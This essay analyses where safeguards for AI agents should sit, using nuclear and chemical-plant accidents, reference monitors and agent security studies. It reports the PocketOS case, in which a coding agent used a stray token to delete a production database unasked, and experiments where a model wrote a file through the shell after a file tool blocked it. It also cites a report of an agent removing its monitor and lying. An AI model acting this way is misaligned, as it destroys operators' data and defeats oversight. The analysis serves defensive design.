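# Placing safeguards where failures occur: layered defence for AI agents

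## AI agents, their safeguards and the idea of layered defence

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent, stop or limit a harmful effect, and it stops a failure only if the failure has to pass through it. Layered defence, or defence in depth, means arranging several safeguards so that harm occurs only if more than one of them fails. Engineers developed the idea for nuclear reactors and other hazardous plants, and computer security specialists adopted it. Developers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that act on computer systems instead of only answering questions.

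### From a model's output to a changed database

A language model by itself produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop, inside software that acts on that text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrid systems that combine an AI model with conventional software, and lists their parts as the model, a memory, a set of tools and the outside environment that the tools reach. Some tools fetch information, for instance by searching the web or reading a file. Others change something, for instance by sending an email, writing a file or running a command. The conventional software around the model, called the harness, gives the model text, reads its output and carries out its requests, which are known as tool calls.

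Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an agent to correct a customer's delivery address. The harness sends the model her request, the shop's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model returns structured text that names a tool, such as one that runs database commands, and supplies the command. The database has not changed yet. The harness recognises the tool call and starts a program to carry it out. That program runs under an operating system account, which determines what files it may open and whether it may use the network. If the operating system permits the connection, the command leaves the agent's environment as egress (outbound network traffic), usually through a firewall or proxy server. The database server requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that establishes who is calling and what that caller may do. If the server accepts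 the credential, it changes the address and returns a confirmation. The harness passes this to the model as more text, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the employee instead of another tool call.

The same act takes a different form at each point on this line. The model receives the employee's own sentence, which may reveal her purpose. The harness receives the text of a command. The operating system handles only a process opening a connection, and the database receives a query and a credential without the conversation that led to them. A check that depends on what the employee wanted is therefore easier to build near the model than at the database. However, a check at the database applies to every query, whatever program sent it.

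### The usual safeguards

Developers place safeguards at nearly every point from the model to the tools it calls. They train the model so that it seldom requests harmful actions; some, for example, train models to keep to their original instructions when a web page contains conflicting ones. At the start of a task, the harness also gives the model written instructions on what the agent may and may not do. Training and written instructions both influence what the model requests, but neither can affect a tool call once the model has produced it.

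Permission checks in the harness compare each tool call with a set of rules and refuse calls that break them. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, keeps lists of allowed and denied commands and asks the user about any command on neither list. Human approval holds a tool call until someone has reviewed and agreed to it, although Kim and colleagues warn that frequent requests wear people down until they approve without much thought. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and resources. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands by default in a sandbox that restricts them to the working directory and cuts off the network. A command may run outside the sandbox only with the user's approval.

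Egress limits restrict which outside addresses the agent's machine can send traffic to, or block outbound traffic entirely. Scoped credentials grant only the access the task needs, so a key for reading orders cannot delete them. Monitoring records the agent's actions and, if alerts have been set up, raises an alarm when those actions look wrong. Backups let the operator restore what the agent has damaged, but they cannot undo the leak of a secret.

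### Trenches, reactors and computers

Wellock (2016), historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase "defence in depth" to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to keep an enemy from breaking through the front. Military metaphors later appealed to the people responsible for the safety of the early plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, during the Manhattan Project. In 1957 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". According to the NRC (2016), this idea has been central to its practice ever since.

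*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the safety advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives a fuller account. Designers first put several barriers between the radioactive material and the environment. The barriers themselves needed protection, so designers added levels of equipment and procedure to keep them intact. An early scheme had three levels: cautious design, control of abnormal operation, and engineered systems to contain an accident. Experience, including the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, led to two more levels: the management of severe accidents and emergency response outside the plant. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails.

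The advisers attach two conditions to this. The levels have to be independent of one another, because a fire or a flood can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Having several levels also does not justify running a plant while one is missing. The IAEA has kept both the sequence of levels and their independence in its basic safety principles, which refer to "consecutive and independent levels of protection" that would all have to fail before harm occurred. However, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) concede in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history of the term at the NRC, that people there have not always used or defined it consistently.

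The requirement that layers be consecutive gets lost when the idea of layered defence is applied in other fields. In war and in reactors, physical layout helps ensure that the layers are encountered in sequence. The trench lines of the Western Front ran from the North Sea to the Swiss border, so an advancing army had to cross them. The radioactive material in a typical power reactor sits inside fuel rods, inside a cooling circuit, inside a containment building, and it can hardly reach the open air without getting through all of these. However, the IAEA's advisers accept that independent levels may not be feasible against some events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel. For these, they rely instead on the choice of materials, regular inspection and extra margins in the design.

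Computer security adopted layered defence even though software has no physical geography. Barriers exist only where somebody has built them, and two programs on the same machine may reach the same file in quite different ways. Kim and colleagues list layered defence among three principles that agent developers should carry over from traditional security. The other two are to give each component only the privileges it needs and to check every access to a sensitive resource.

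### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered defence, the Swiss cheese model, comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the comparison with cheese a few years later.

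*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, gave layered defence its familiar image, in which each defence is a slice of Swiss cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. The holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice does not usually matter, but harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are mostly brief. Latent conditions, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow, arise from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and may go unnoticed for years. Reason considers latent conditions the better target because an organisation can find and repair them before anything goes wrong.

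Larouzee and Le Coze report that other safety researchers criticise the picture for reducing an accident to a straight line of causes, for being static, and for assuming that its barriers are independent. They defend it as a drawing that lets people from different professions think about accidents together. Reason himself conceded that no experiment could refute it.

The arrow in Reason's Swiss cheese drawing is a problem for deciding where to place safeguards, because it runs straight through the stack. The hazard therefore meets every slice, and the only question is whether it passes through a hole. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, found that even people familiar with the drawing interpreted it differently, including the arrow. He surveyed professionals in health care quality and analysed the answers of the 85 who claimed to know the model well. Even in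 this self-selected sample, only 48 per cent recognised the arrow as the path from hazard to harm. Asked how to make the system safer, 89 per cent chose plugging a hole and 32 per cent chose adding a slice. The other options were removing a slice, adding a hole and making the slices thinner. The questionnaire did not include moving a slice to where the hazard goes, and nothing in the drawing suggests it.

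The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality gives a more careful reading in its glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model*, which ties each slice to one particular hazard. Its example is surgery on the wrong part of the body, where the slices include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a second check in the operating room. If the patient receives the wrong drug during the same operation, the error has not passed through a hole in any of these slices, because none of them covers drug errors. Adding a fourth way of marking the site would not reduce that risk.

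The shop's agent can be in the same position. Its harness may hold every call to the database tool for approval, but the agent may also have a general tool for running scripts. Unless the approval rule also covers scripts, a script containing the same database command can reach the customer records without approval. A more attentive reviewer wouldn't prevent this, because the reviewer never sees the script.

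### Layered defence as advice for agents

Surveys of agent security now routinely recommend layered defence. Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers published between 2023 and October 2025 and organised the defences in them into layers. The first layer filters what the model reads and the last checks what the agent sends out. Their scheme also includes access control, monitoring and human approval. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) divides defences into an interface layer, a core layer and a runtime layer, and classifies them by where they take effect as well as by what they counter.

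The six open-source agents that Kim and colleagues compared fell well short of the advice. None tracked how untrusted data influenced the agent's actions. All six kept logs, but none had automatic detection, so a person would have to read the logs afterwards. Of the three coding agents, only Codex ran each command in a sandbox by default; the other two left it to users to run the whole agent inside a container. These products change quickly, so the comparison may no longer hold. Kim and colleagues also point out that layers can interfere with each other, as when a filter removes safety instructions that a later check relies on.

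Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, comes closer to addressing where safeguards should be placed. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. That claim is largely true by the definition of "confined", so the accompanying count of papers is more informative. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by how long an attack takes to unfold, and found no published defence in seven of the 28 resulting combinations, three of which contained documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

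A repair to AutoGPT, a widely used open-source agent, is a small example of why a safeguard's position matters. One of its configuration files had no write protection, so a model that had taken in malicious text from a web page could overwrite it and affect the whole machine at the next restart. The developers made the file read-only, which blocks overwriting whatever prompted it, provided the agent cannot lift the protection itself. Kim and colleagues regard this as half a repair because web pages can still mislead the model, and they would add a filter on incoming pages. They are right about the model, but that filter would not stop an overwrite that began with the model's own mistake.

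## What it means for a safeguard to be on the failure path

The shop's approval rule protects the customer records when the agent uses the database tool, but not when it uses a script. A route is any sequence of actions the agent could take that ends in a given harmful effect. The failure path is the route that a particular failure takes from its cause to the harm. A designer has to consider every route in advance, but an investigator can follow a single failure path and examine the safeguards near it.

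### Routes and cuts

A designer can draw a diagram of how an agent could cause a harmful effect, such as the deletion of the shop's customer records. The agent is on the left and the effect is on the right. The points that a request can reach are between them: the database tool, the script tool, the database server, and the control interface of the company that rents storage to the shop. An arrow runs from one point to another wherever an action can lead from the first to the second. Every chain of arrows from the agent to the effect is a route, and a safeguard can act only on routes that include an arrow it guards.

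A set of safeguards covers the effect if every route to it crosses at least one of them. Graph theorists call such a set a cut, because removing the guarded arrows would disconnect one side of the drawing from the other. Suppose the shop has an approval rule for the database tool, a database account that cannot delete records, and an agreement that the storage company will hold every deletion for two days.

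| Route to deleted records | Approval rule | Limited database account | Two-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tool, then database server | crossed | crossed | not crossed |
| Script, then database server | not crossed | crossed | not crossed |
| Script, then storage company | not crossed | not crossed | crossed |

The approval rule and the limited account do not form a cut, because a script can avoid both by asking the storage company to delete everything. Replacing the approval rule with the two-day hold creates a cut. Adding the approval rule back then puts a second safeguard on the route through the database tool but leaves the other routes unchanged.

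The depth of a defence is the number of safeguards on its least protected route. The shop has three safeguards but a depth of one. Adding a second reviewer for the database tool would bring the total to four and leave the depth at one. Without the two-day hold, the depth would be zero, however many checks the shop placed on its database. Counting safeguards this way leaves out differences in their reliability and the chance that two fail together, so it can reveal a route with no safeguards but cannot measure how strong the protection is on the others.

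The drawing also shows only the routes its author knows about. Connecting another tool or leaving a password in a file opens new routes, so the shop may lose its cut from one day to the next even if nobody changes its safeguards.

### Four conditions for a single failure

A cut guarantees that a harmful action will meet a safeguard, but the safeguard may still be unable to do anything about it. Four conditions have to hold before it can stop a particular failure:

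1. The action passes through the safeguard.
2. The safeguard is working at that moment.
3. The safeguard can stop the action and does not merely record it.
4. The safeguard acts before the harm occurs.

The shop's approval rule fails the first condition whenever the agent uses a script. A rule that someone switched off during testing and forgot to switch back on is in the right place but not working. A log entry may describe a deletion accurately, but it cannot prevent it. Someone who reads the alerts each morning may have the power to stop the agent, but will be too late to save records it deleted overnight.

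Depending on the fault, the shop would have to extend the approval rule to scripts, switch the forgotten rule back on, connect the log to something that can block a command, or have somebody on duty at night.

A safeguard can also fail even when it meets all four conditions, for example when a reviewer sees the command, has the power to refuse it, and approves it by mistake. The holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model describe this kind of lapse well, because the hazard does reach the safeguard.

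### Safeguards and protection layers in process safety

Chemical engineers had to draw a similar distinction for plants with alarms, relief valves, blast walls and procedures. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), people sometimes decided how many protections a plant needed by subjective argument or emotional appeal, and occasionally the loudest person won. The Center, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), wanted a procedure that would give consistent answers.

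In layer of protection analysis, a team lists the safeguards that might prevent one accident scenario, then decides which of them count as independent protection layers. An independent protection layer can stop the scenario by itself, whatever caused it and whatever else has failed. The team counts only these layers when it estimates how often the accident will happen. GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a guide for users of industrial software, describes independent protection layers as a subset of safeguards.

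Primatech, a process safety firm, explains that a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable to qualify. It is effective if it can prevent or limit the consequence in question when it works as designed. SIS-TECH, an engineering firm, has a closely related requirement called specificity, which means that the safeguard must be able to detect and deal with a specified event, such as a runaway reaction. A safeguard is independent if neither the original cause nor the failure of another safeguard can disable it. It is auditable if people can inspect or test it to establish that it would work.

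Analysts apply these tests to one scenario at a time because a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another. A single list of safeguards for the whole plant would not show this difference. AIChE's *LOPA*, a short introduction to the method, describes analysts as working on "cause-consequence pairs". Suppose a petrol tank has a level gauge and an alarm that takes its reading from the gauge. If the operator forgets to stop a delivery, the gauge keeps rising, the alarm sounds, and somebody can close the valve. If the delivery continues because the gauge has stuck, the alarm doesn't sound. The alarm may therefore count as a layer against the operator's mistake but not against the stuck gauge.

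The three tests overlap with the four conditions. Effectiveness covers whether the action passes through the safeguard and whether the safeguard can stop it in time, and auditability provides the evidence that the safeguard is working. Independence goes beyond those conditions because it also concerns the other safeguards.

Applying the tests can shorten a list of protections. The Center reports that at least one company greatly reduced its number of safety-critical items this way, after staff had kept adding equipment on a "better safe than sorry" basis. But even professionals misapply the method. Primatech describes mistakes in qualifying safeguards as common, and *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?*, a paper drawing on more than 15 years of practice, reports frequent confusion among analysts and the people who install and operate the layers. The method also depends on somebody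 having written down the scenario.

### Three Mile Island: running pumps and closed valves

Early on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Steam generators carry heat away from a reactor, and without fresh water they boil dry. Three emergency pumps started automatically, and within fourteen seconds an operator noted that they were running. None of their water reached the steam generators, because each of the two supply lines had a closed valve. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that crews made no systematic check of the valves when shifts changed.

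The emergency water supply was in the right place and its pumps were running, but the system as a whole was not working. Such a safeguard consists of pumps, pipes and valves, so the running pumps did not prove that water was arriving.

An operator opened those valves after eight minutes, and the inquiry concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the confusion in the control room. The serious damage resulted from a relief valve that correctly opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open. Cooling water drained from the reactor through it for two hours and 22 minutes. The valve's indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

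High-pressure pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water. The operators, who had been trained to avoid filling the system completely, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission judged that if they had not cut the flow, the pumps would have prevented damage to the core, even with the relief valve stuck open. The pumps therefore met all four conditions until the operators turned them down. The operators also had a backup valve that could shut off the leak, but they did not close it until 6.22, when the water had already fallen below the top of the core.

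The Commission traced part of the problem to the choice of scenarios. Before the accident, the NRC had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system and paid too little attention to small leaks, although a 1974 study for its predecessor had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve.

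### Buncefield: a switch that could not work

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded. The accident injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days. The Competent Authority, made up of the two regulators that jointly oversee major hazards in England and Wales, published the official explanation in *Buncefield* (2011).

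An automatic gauge measured the level of petrol in the tank and sent it to a screen in the control room, with alarms at three successive heights. At 3.05 that morning the gauge stuck while the tank went on filling. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none could sound. A count of safeguards would have included all three, but none was an independent layer of protection against a stuck gauge.

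The tank also had a high-level switch, set above the alarms and independent of the gauge. When the rising petrol lifted the tank's floating lid to the switch, the switch should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded its own alarm. It was on the failure path because the lid would reach it before petrol could spill.

The switch's weakness was its test lever. When the lever was horizontal, the switch was ready to act. Raising the lever simulated the arrival of the lid and set off the alarm circuit. Lowering it was useful only in tanks where the same model of switch detected a low level; in Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was needed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer had not explained this. The installers apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lowered position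 after a test or drop into it.

Maintenance staff did test the switch. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the tests indicated that it worked, although operating staff said otherwise. Both could have been right, because the test checked the alarm circuit with the lever raised, not where the lever would rest afterwards. Auditors checked whether safety systems were in place but did not find out whether they were effective or whether anyone used them.

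Other protections at the depot failed for different reasons. The control-room screen showed an emergency stop button that nobody had connected to the system, and some supervisors did not know this. The bund around the tank, a wall meant to contain spilled liquid, later leaked at its joints in the fire, but even a sound bund would not have held back the vapour. People noticed the vapour cloud and someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

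One supervisor had asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. He was right to want another layer, but a second switch of the same design, installed by the same contractor, would probably have lacked its padlock too.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database that the firm's customers were using. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the data.

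The two main accounts come from parties with reasons to blame each other. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a little over a day after the deletion, when he did not know whether Railway could recover anything. Abdelwahab gave Railway's version after the recovery, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

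They agree on the central events. Crane had given the agent a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem, and the model chose to solve it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to send one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send the company commands. The volume held the production data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

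| Safeguard | Where it sat | Did the deletion pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | In the text given to the model | The model received the rules, by Crane's account, but they could not block a command |
| Cursor's guardrails | In the coding tool, between the model and the computer | The command passed through the tool; whether a guardrail examined it remains unclear |
| Token scope | At Railway's API | Yes, but the token gave access to the whole account, so the API accepted the request |
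| Confirmation and delayed deletion | In Railway's dashboard | No; the API had neither |
| Backups | Partly with the volume and partly off site | Not before the deletion; they mattered only for recovery |

The written rules were the only safeguard that addressed the model's decision. Crane says the instructions from Cursor and from his own project told the model not to guess and not to run destructive commands unless a user asked. When he asked the agent for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken. This "confession", as Crane calls it, is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to his question. But it reproduces one of the rules, which concerned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion was not a git command, and although a sensible reader would extend the rule to cover it, nothing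 forced the model to do so.

Less is certain about Cursor's guardrails, which Abdelwahab does not discuss. Crane quotes company documentation saying that they stop commands that could destroy production environments, and he concludes that they failed to do so. He does not establish whether the guardrail was switched off, did not inspect this kind of request, or inspected the request and let it through. These possibilities correspond to different conditions in the list above and would need different repairs.

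Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about token scope. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, says that every Railway token has full powers and cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens restrict which part of the system a program can reach, while Crane wanted one that restricted what it could do there. A token for the staging environment should have kept the agent away from production. But a token for managing the production site's domains would presumably have covered the production volume too, unless Railway could also limit it to domains.

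The clearest case of a safeguard in the wrong place is the delay on deletions. Anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The dashboard also asked for confirmation before deleting a whole project and collected proposed changes so a person could review them together. Until the week of the incident, deleting the same volume through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone. By Abdelwahab's own description, deployment scripts had always used the API in this way, although his statement that the agent "skipped past" Railway's protections makes it sound like an evasion.

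Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, so the delay now applies to the deletion itself, whichever interface the request comes through. This is an improvement, and Abdelwahab concludes that the problem cannot happen again. He may be right about deleted volumes, but an agent with a database password could still empty the tables inside a volume without deleting it.

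He is also too confident about Railway's connector for AI tools. He says an agent using it cannot "go rogue" because it offers only a fixed set of tools, but that can be true only of what the agent does through the connector. If there is also a powerful token on the machine, the agent can use it to act without going through the connector.

Crane reported that the volume's backups were lost along with the volume and that he had restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, found that Crane and Railway agreed the data had been restored. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, still lists significant data loss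 and does not mention the recovery.

### Hard cases

Some protections remove a route instead of guarding it. If Crane had not left the token on the machine, the agent could not have used it, even with no safeguard in the command's path. In the drawing, this erases an arrow. Chemical engineering has a precedent for counting such measures, since the Center for Chemical Process Safety includes the design of the process itself among a plant's protection layers. A missing route protects against a harmful effect at least as well as a guarded one, but anyone who saves a new token can bring the route back without noticing.

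Confirmation steps are hard to classify because their effect depends on who is acting. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first suggestion is to make the caller type the volume's name. That would make a distracted person pause, but an agent can type the name as easily as it can send the original request. His other suggestions, such as approval by text message, come closer to meeting his standard if the agent cannot read the messages.

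Whether a backup is on the failure path depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. It cannot stop a command from deleting data, but it can keep the deletion from becoming a permanent loss. PocketOS suffered the deletion but not the permanent loss. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Recovering the data later could not undo that disruption. A 48-hour delay would not prevent such disruption either if the volume becomes unavailable as soon as someone requests its deletion.

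In process safety, a protection layer may either prevent an event or limit its consequences. The bund at Buncefield was the second kind, since it stood between the spill and the groundwater and had no part in preventing the spill. Anyone who claims that a safeguard is on the failure path therefore has to name the harm as well as the cause.

A backup also has to survive the event that makes it necessary. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he argues that such copies don't protect against any failure that matters. He overstates this, because a copy on the same volume could still help after a mistaken change to a few records, though it is lost when a single command deletes the whole volume. Abdelwahab says that the API request triggered a cascading deletion, which made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway now delays the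 deletion of backups as well. The company also keeps disaster copies off site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery, or whether a customer's token can reach the off-site ones. If it can, those copies protect against the agent's mistake at PocketOS, but not against an agent that then deletes the backups too.

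## Checks that every action must pass

Railway fixed its deletion delay by attaching it to the deletion itself. Computer security has had a general form of this fix since the 1970s. The designer puts a check at the point where every request for something valuable has to arrive, rather than trying to guard each way of reaching it.

In the drawing of routes, that point is the last arrow before the harmful effect. The last arrows always form a cut, because every route ends with one of them. The shop has two last arrows, one at the database server and one at the storage company. It needs a check on both, but it no longer has to foresee every tool, script or stray password that might lead to them.

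### The reference monitor

James Anderson described this kind of check, which he called a reference monitor, in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor examines each attempt by a program to use a resource, such as a file, and allows or refuses it. Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the usual name, complete mediation, to the underlying rule that a system should check every access to every protected object. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) judge the protections in AI agents by Anderson's three criteria. The monitor must run on every access, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough for people to show that it is correct.

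The shop's approval rule is not always invoked, because it covers the database tool but not scripts. Suppose the shop extends the rule to scripts and stores it in a settings file that the agent can edit. The rule now applies to every command, but it is not tamper-proof. The agent could change the file, perhaps while fixing an unrelated problem, and then delete the records without breaking any rule still in force. Li and colleagues found that three widely used coding agents could all overwrite their own settings files in a mode that relaxes permission checks. They did not test whether the new settings took effect.

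Next, suppose the shop puts the rule out of the agent's reach but has a second language model judge whether each command is safe. Staff can test this model on a thousand commands, but they cannot show that it would refuse every deletion, so it is not verifiable. A database account without permission to delete is easier to verify, because an administrator can read the list of its permissions. She must still trust the database software to enforce the list, but that software's behaviour does not depend on how somebody words a command. For at least one operating system kernel, seL4, researchers have even produced a mathematical proof of correctness.

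By the same criteria, written instructions to a model fail on all three counts.

### Between the check and the action

A monitor can check every action and still allow the wrong one if something changes before the action takes place. Security specialists call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. For example, an employee of the shop might read a clean-up script and approve it as harmless. If a second agent edits the script before the first one runs it, the harness executes commands that nobody has approved. The harness can prevent this by saving the version the employee read and running that version.

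Li and colleagues tested a milder version, in which an agent reads a file, somebody else edits it, and the agent then saves a version based on the old text. Of the built-in file tools they tried, only Claude Code's detected the change and refused to save. The others overwrote the newer edit, as did writes through the shell, the general tool for running commands, under all three agents. But when a real model was making the decisions, the edit survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model reread the file or added to it instead of replacing it. A different model might not do this, and without a check, the software would not stop it from overwriting the edit.

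Network checks have a similar weakness. A harness may approve a web address by name, but the computer must translate that name into a numerical address before connecting, and the translation can change after the approval. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking at the moment of connection. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, translate permitted names in advance, fix the resulting numerical addresses for a stated period, and require a new assessment if they change.

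Remembered permissions widen the gap between check and action much further. If an employee approves one database command and tells the harness not to ask again, every later command of that kind depends on a judgement she made about a different one. Asking her each time would narrow the gap but wear her out. The database server can check a permission and carry out the command as one indivisible step, whereas a check in the harness always leaves some time in which another program can act.

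### Where to put the check

An agent's developers can check its actions at several points between the model and the thing they want to protect.

| Place of the check | Routes it covers | Information available to it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | Those that use this tool | The exact operation and its details | Developers must repeat the check in every other tool |
| Harness | Every tool call, but not what a program does once started | The user's request, the conversation and the text of the call | A delay on each call, and false alarms |
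| Operating-system process | Everything the agent's programs do on that machine | Files, programs and connections | Legitimate work fails until somebody widens the limits |
| Network | All traffic leaving the environment, if there is only one way out | The destination, and the content if the check can decrypt it | Somebody must maintain the list of permitted destinations |
| Resource itself | Every request to this resource, from any program or person | The operation and the caller's credential | Each resource needs its own check, and another company may own it |

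The harness is an attractive place for a check because it has access to the conversation as well as the command. But when the agent asks to run a script, the harness receives only one tool call, even though the script may perform many actions. The check therefore has to predict what the script will do.

David and colleagues show that no method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. Such a method would also determine whether any given program finishes. Someone could write a script that runs the program to the end and then attempts the forbidden action, so that the script attempts it only if the program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program finishes. An inspector of scripts must therefore sometimes reject a harmless one, let a harmful one through or give no answer. A check further along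 the route avoids this problem because it only has to judge the action that has just arrived.

The operating system is the nearest such place. A sandbox around the agent's processes also applies to any script they start, whichever tool they use to start it. The sandbox has to isolate those processes from the user's other programs, because Li and colleagues found that under all three agents a process could read passwords and keys held by another of the user's processes. The operating system has little information about what happens on other machines. As David and colleagues point out, a check in the kernel can identify the destination of an encrypted web request, but not whether the request would read or change data. In the PocketOS case, such a check could have blocked all requests to Railway, but it could not have blocked the deletion while allowing harmless requests.

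A network check on destinations has the same limit, although it can cover many machines at once. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published on 16 October 2026 ten voluntary practices for managing AI control incidents. One recommendation is to send the agent's required network access through a monitored gateway. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can distinguish a deletion from other requests, but it also handles every password that passes through it.

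A check at the resource covers the most routes to a given harm. A database server that refuses deletions blocks them whether they come from the database tool, a script, or an employee. But if the agent uses the employee's credential, the server cannot refuse the agent without refusing the employee too. Li and colleagues observe that coding agents usually have no identity of their own and act with the user's full authority. The shop could solve this by giving the agent its own database account. It cannot install its own check at the storage company, though, so it has to choose from the restrictions the company offers.

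The best place to enforce a rule depends on what the rule needs to take into account. A rule against deleting customer records applies whatever anyone's purpose is, so the shop should enforce it at the database and the storage company. If the agent may refund only customers who have complained, the shop would have to check the conversation in the harness. It could also limit the size of refunds at the payment service in case that check fails.

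### Refused by one tool, completed by another

*Ring-0 by Default*, published in October 2026, gives the most detailed account so far of where existing agents place their checks. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, which operating systems reserve for their own core. The title exaggerates slightly, because an agent running under a user's account cannot do what the operating system forbids that user. The paper's criticism is that nothing inside the agent separates trusted from untrusted activity, so every request the model makes has the same authority, no matter who wrote the text that prompted it.

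Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, ranging from file access to scheduling, and looked for a counterpart of each in today's agents.

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over with essentially the same behaviour | 11 | Reading files |
| Present, but the protection depends on the model or another path avoids it | 26 | Keeping file access inside a working folder |
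| Missing | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Present, but working so differently that the old reasoning fails | 14 | An activity log that the agent itself writes |

Only four of the 11 mechanisms that carried over are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and its computer. The count of 65 is less informative than it looks because it gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary and depends on how the textbooks divide up their subject. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the researchers based their verdict on their own analysis of documentation and design, and they acknowledge that failing to find a mechanism does not prove it is absent.

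The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sixteen results matched the earlier verdict, seven made it more precise, and two changed it from missing to present but weak. Each run used a fresh container with no internet connection. When an experiment needed a real model, they used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with all three agents.

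The experiments used three kinds of run, including scripted runs and real-model runs. In a scripted run, a fixed program issued the tool calls in place of the model. This showed whether the harness would block an action, regardless of what a model might have chosen to do. In a real-model run, GPT-6.1 Sol received a task and made its own decisions, which showed whether the action would happen in practice. The researchers judged the outcome by inspecting the container afterwards instead of trusting the agent's messages, because one tool had earlier reported a deletion that the agent's software had refused.

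One experiment involved writing a harmless file outside the agent's working folder. In scripted runs in bypass mode, which relaxes permission checks, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked the write, while the other two agents' file tools allowed it. But the shell could write the file under all three agents. In the real-model runs, the model controlling Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell all five times, four of them after the file tool had blocked it.

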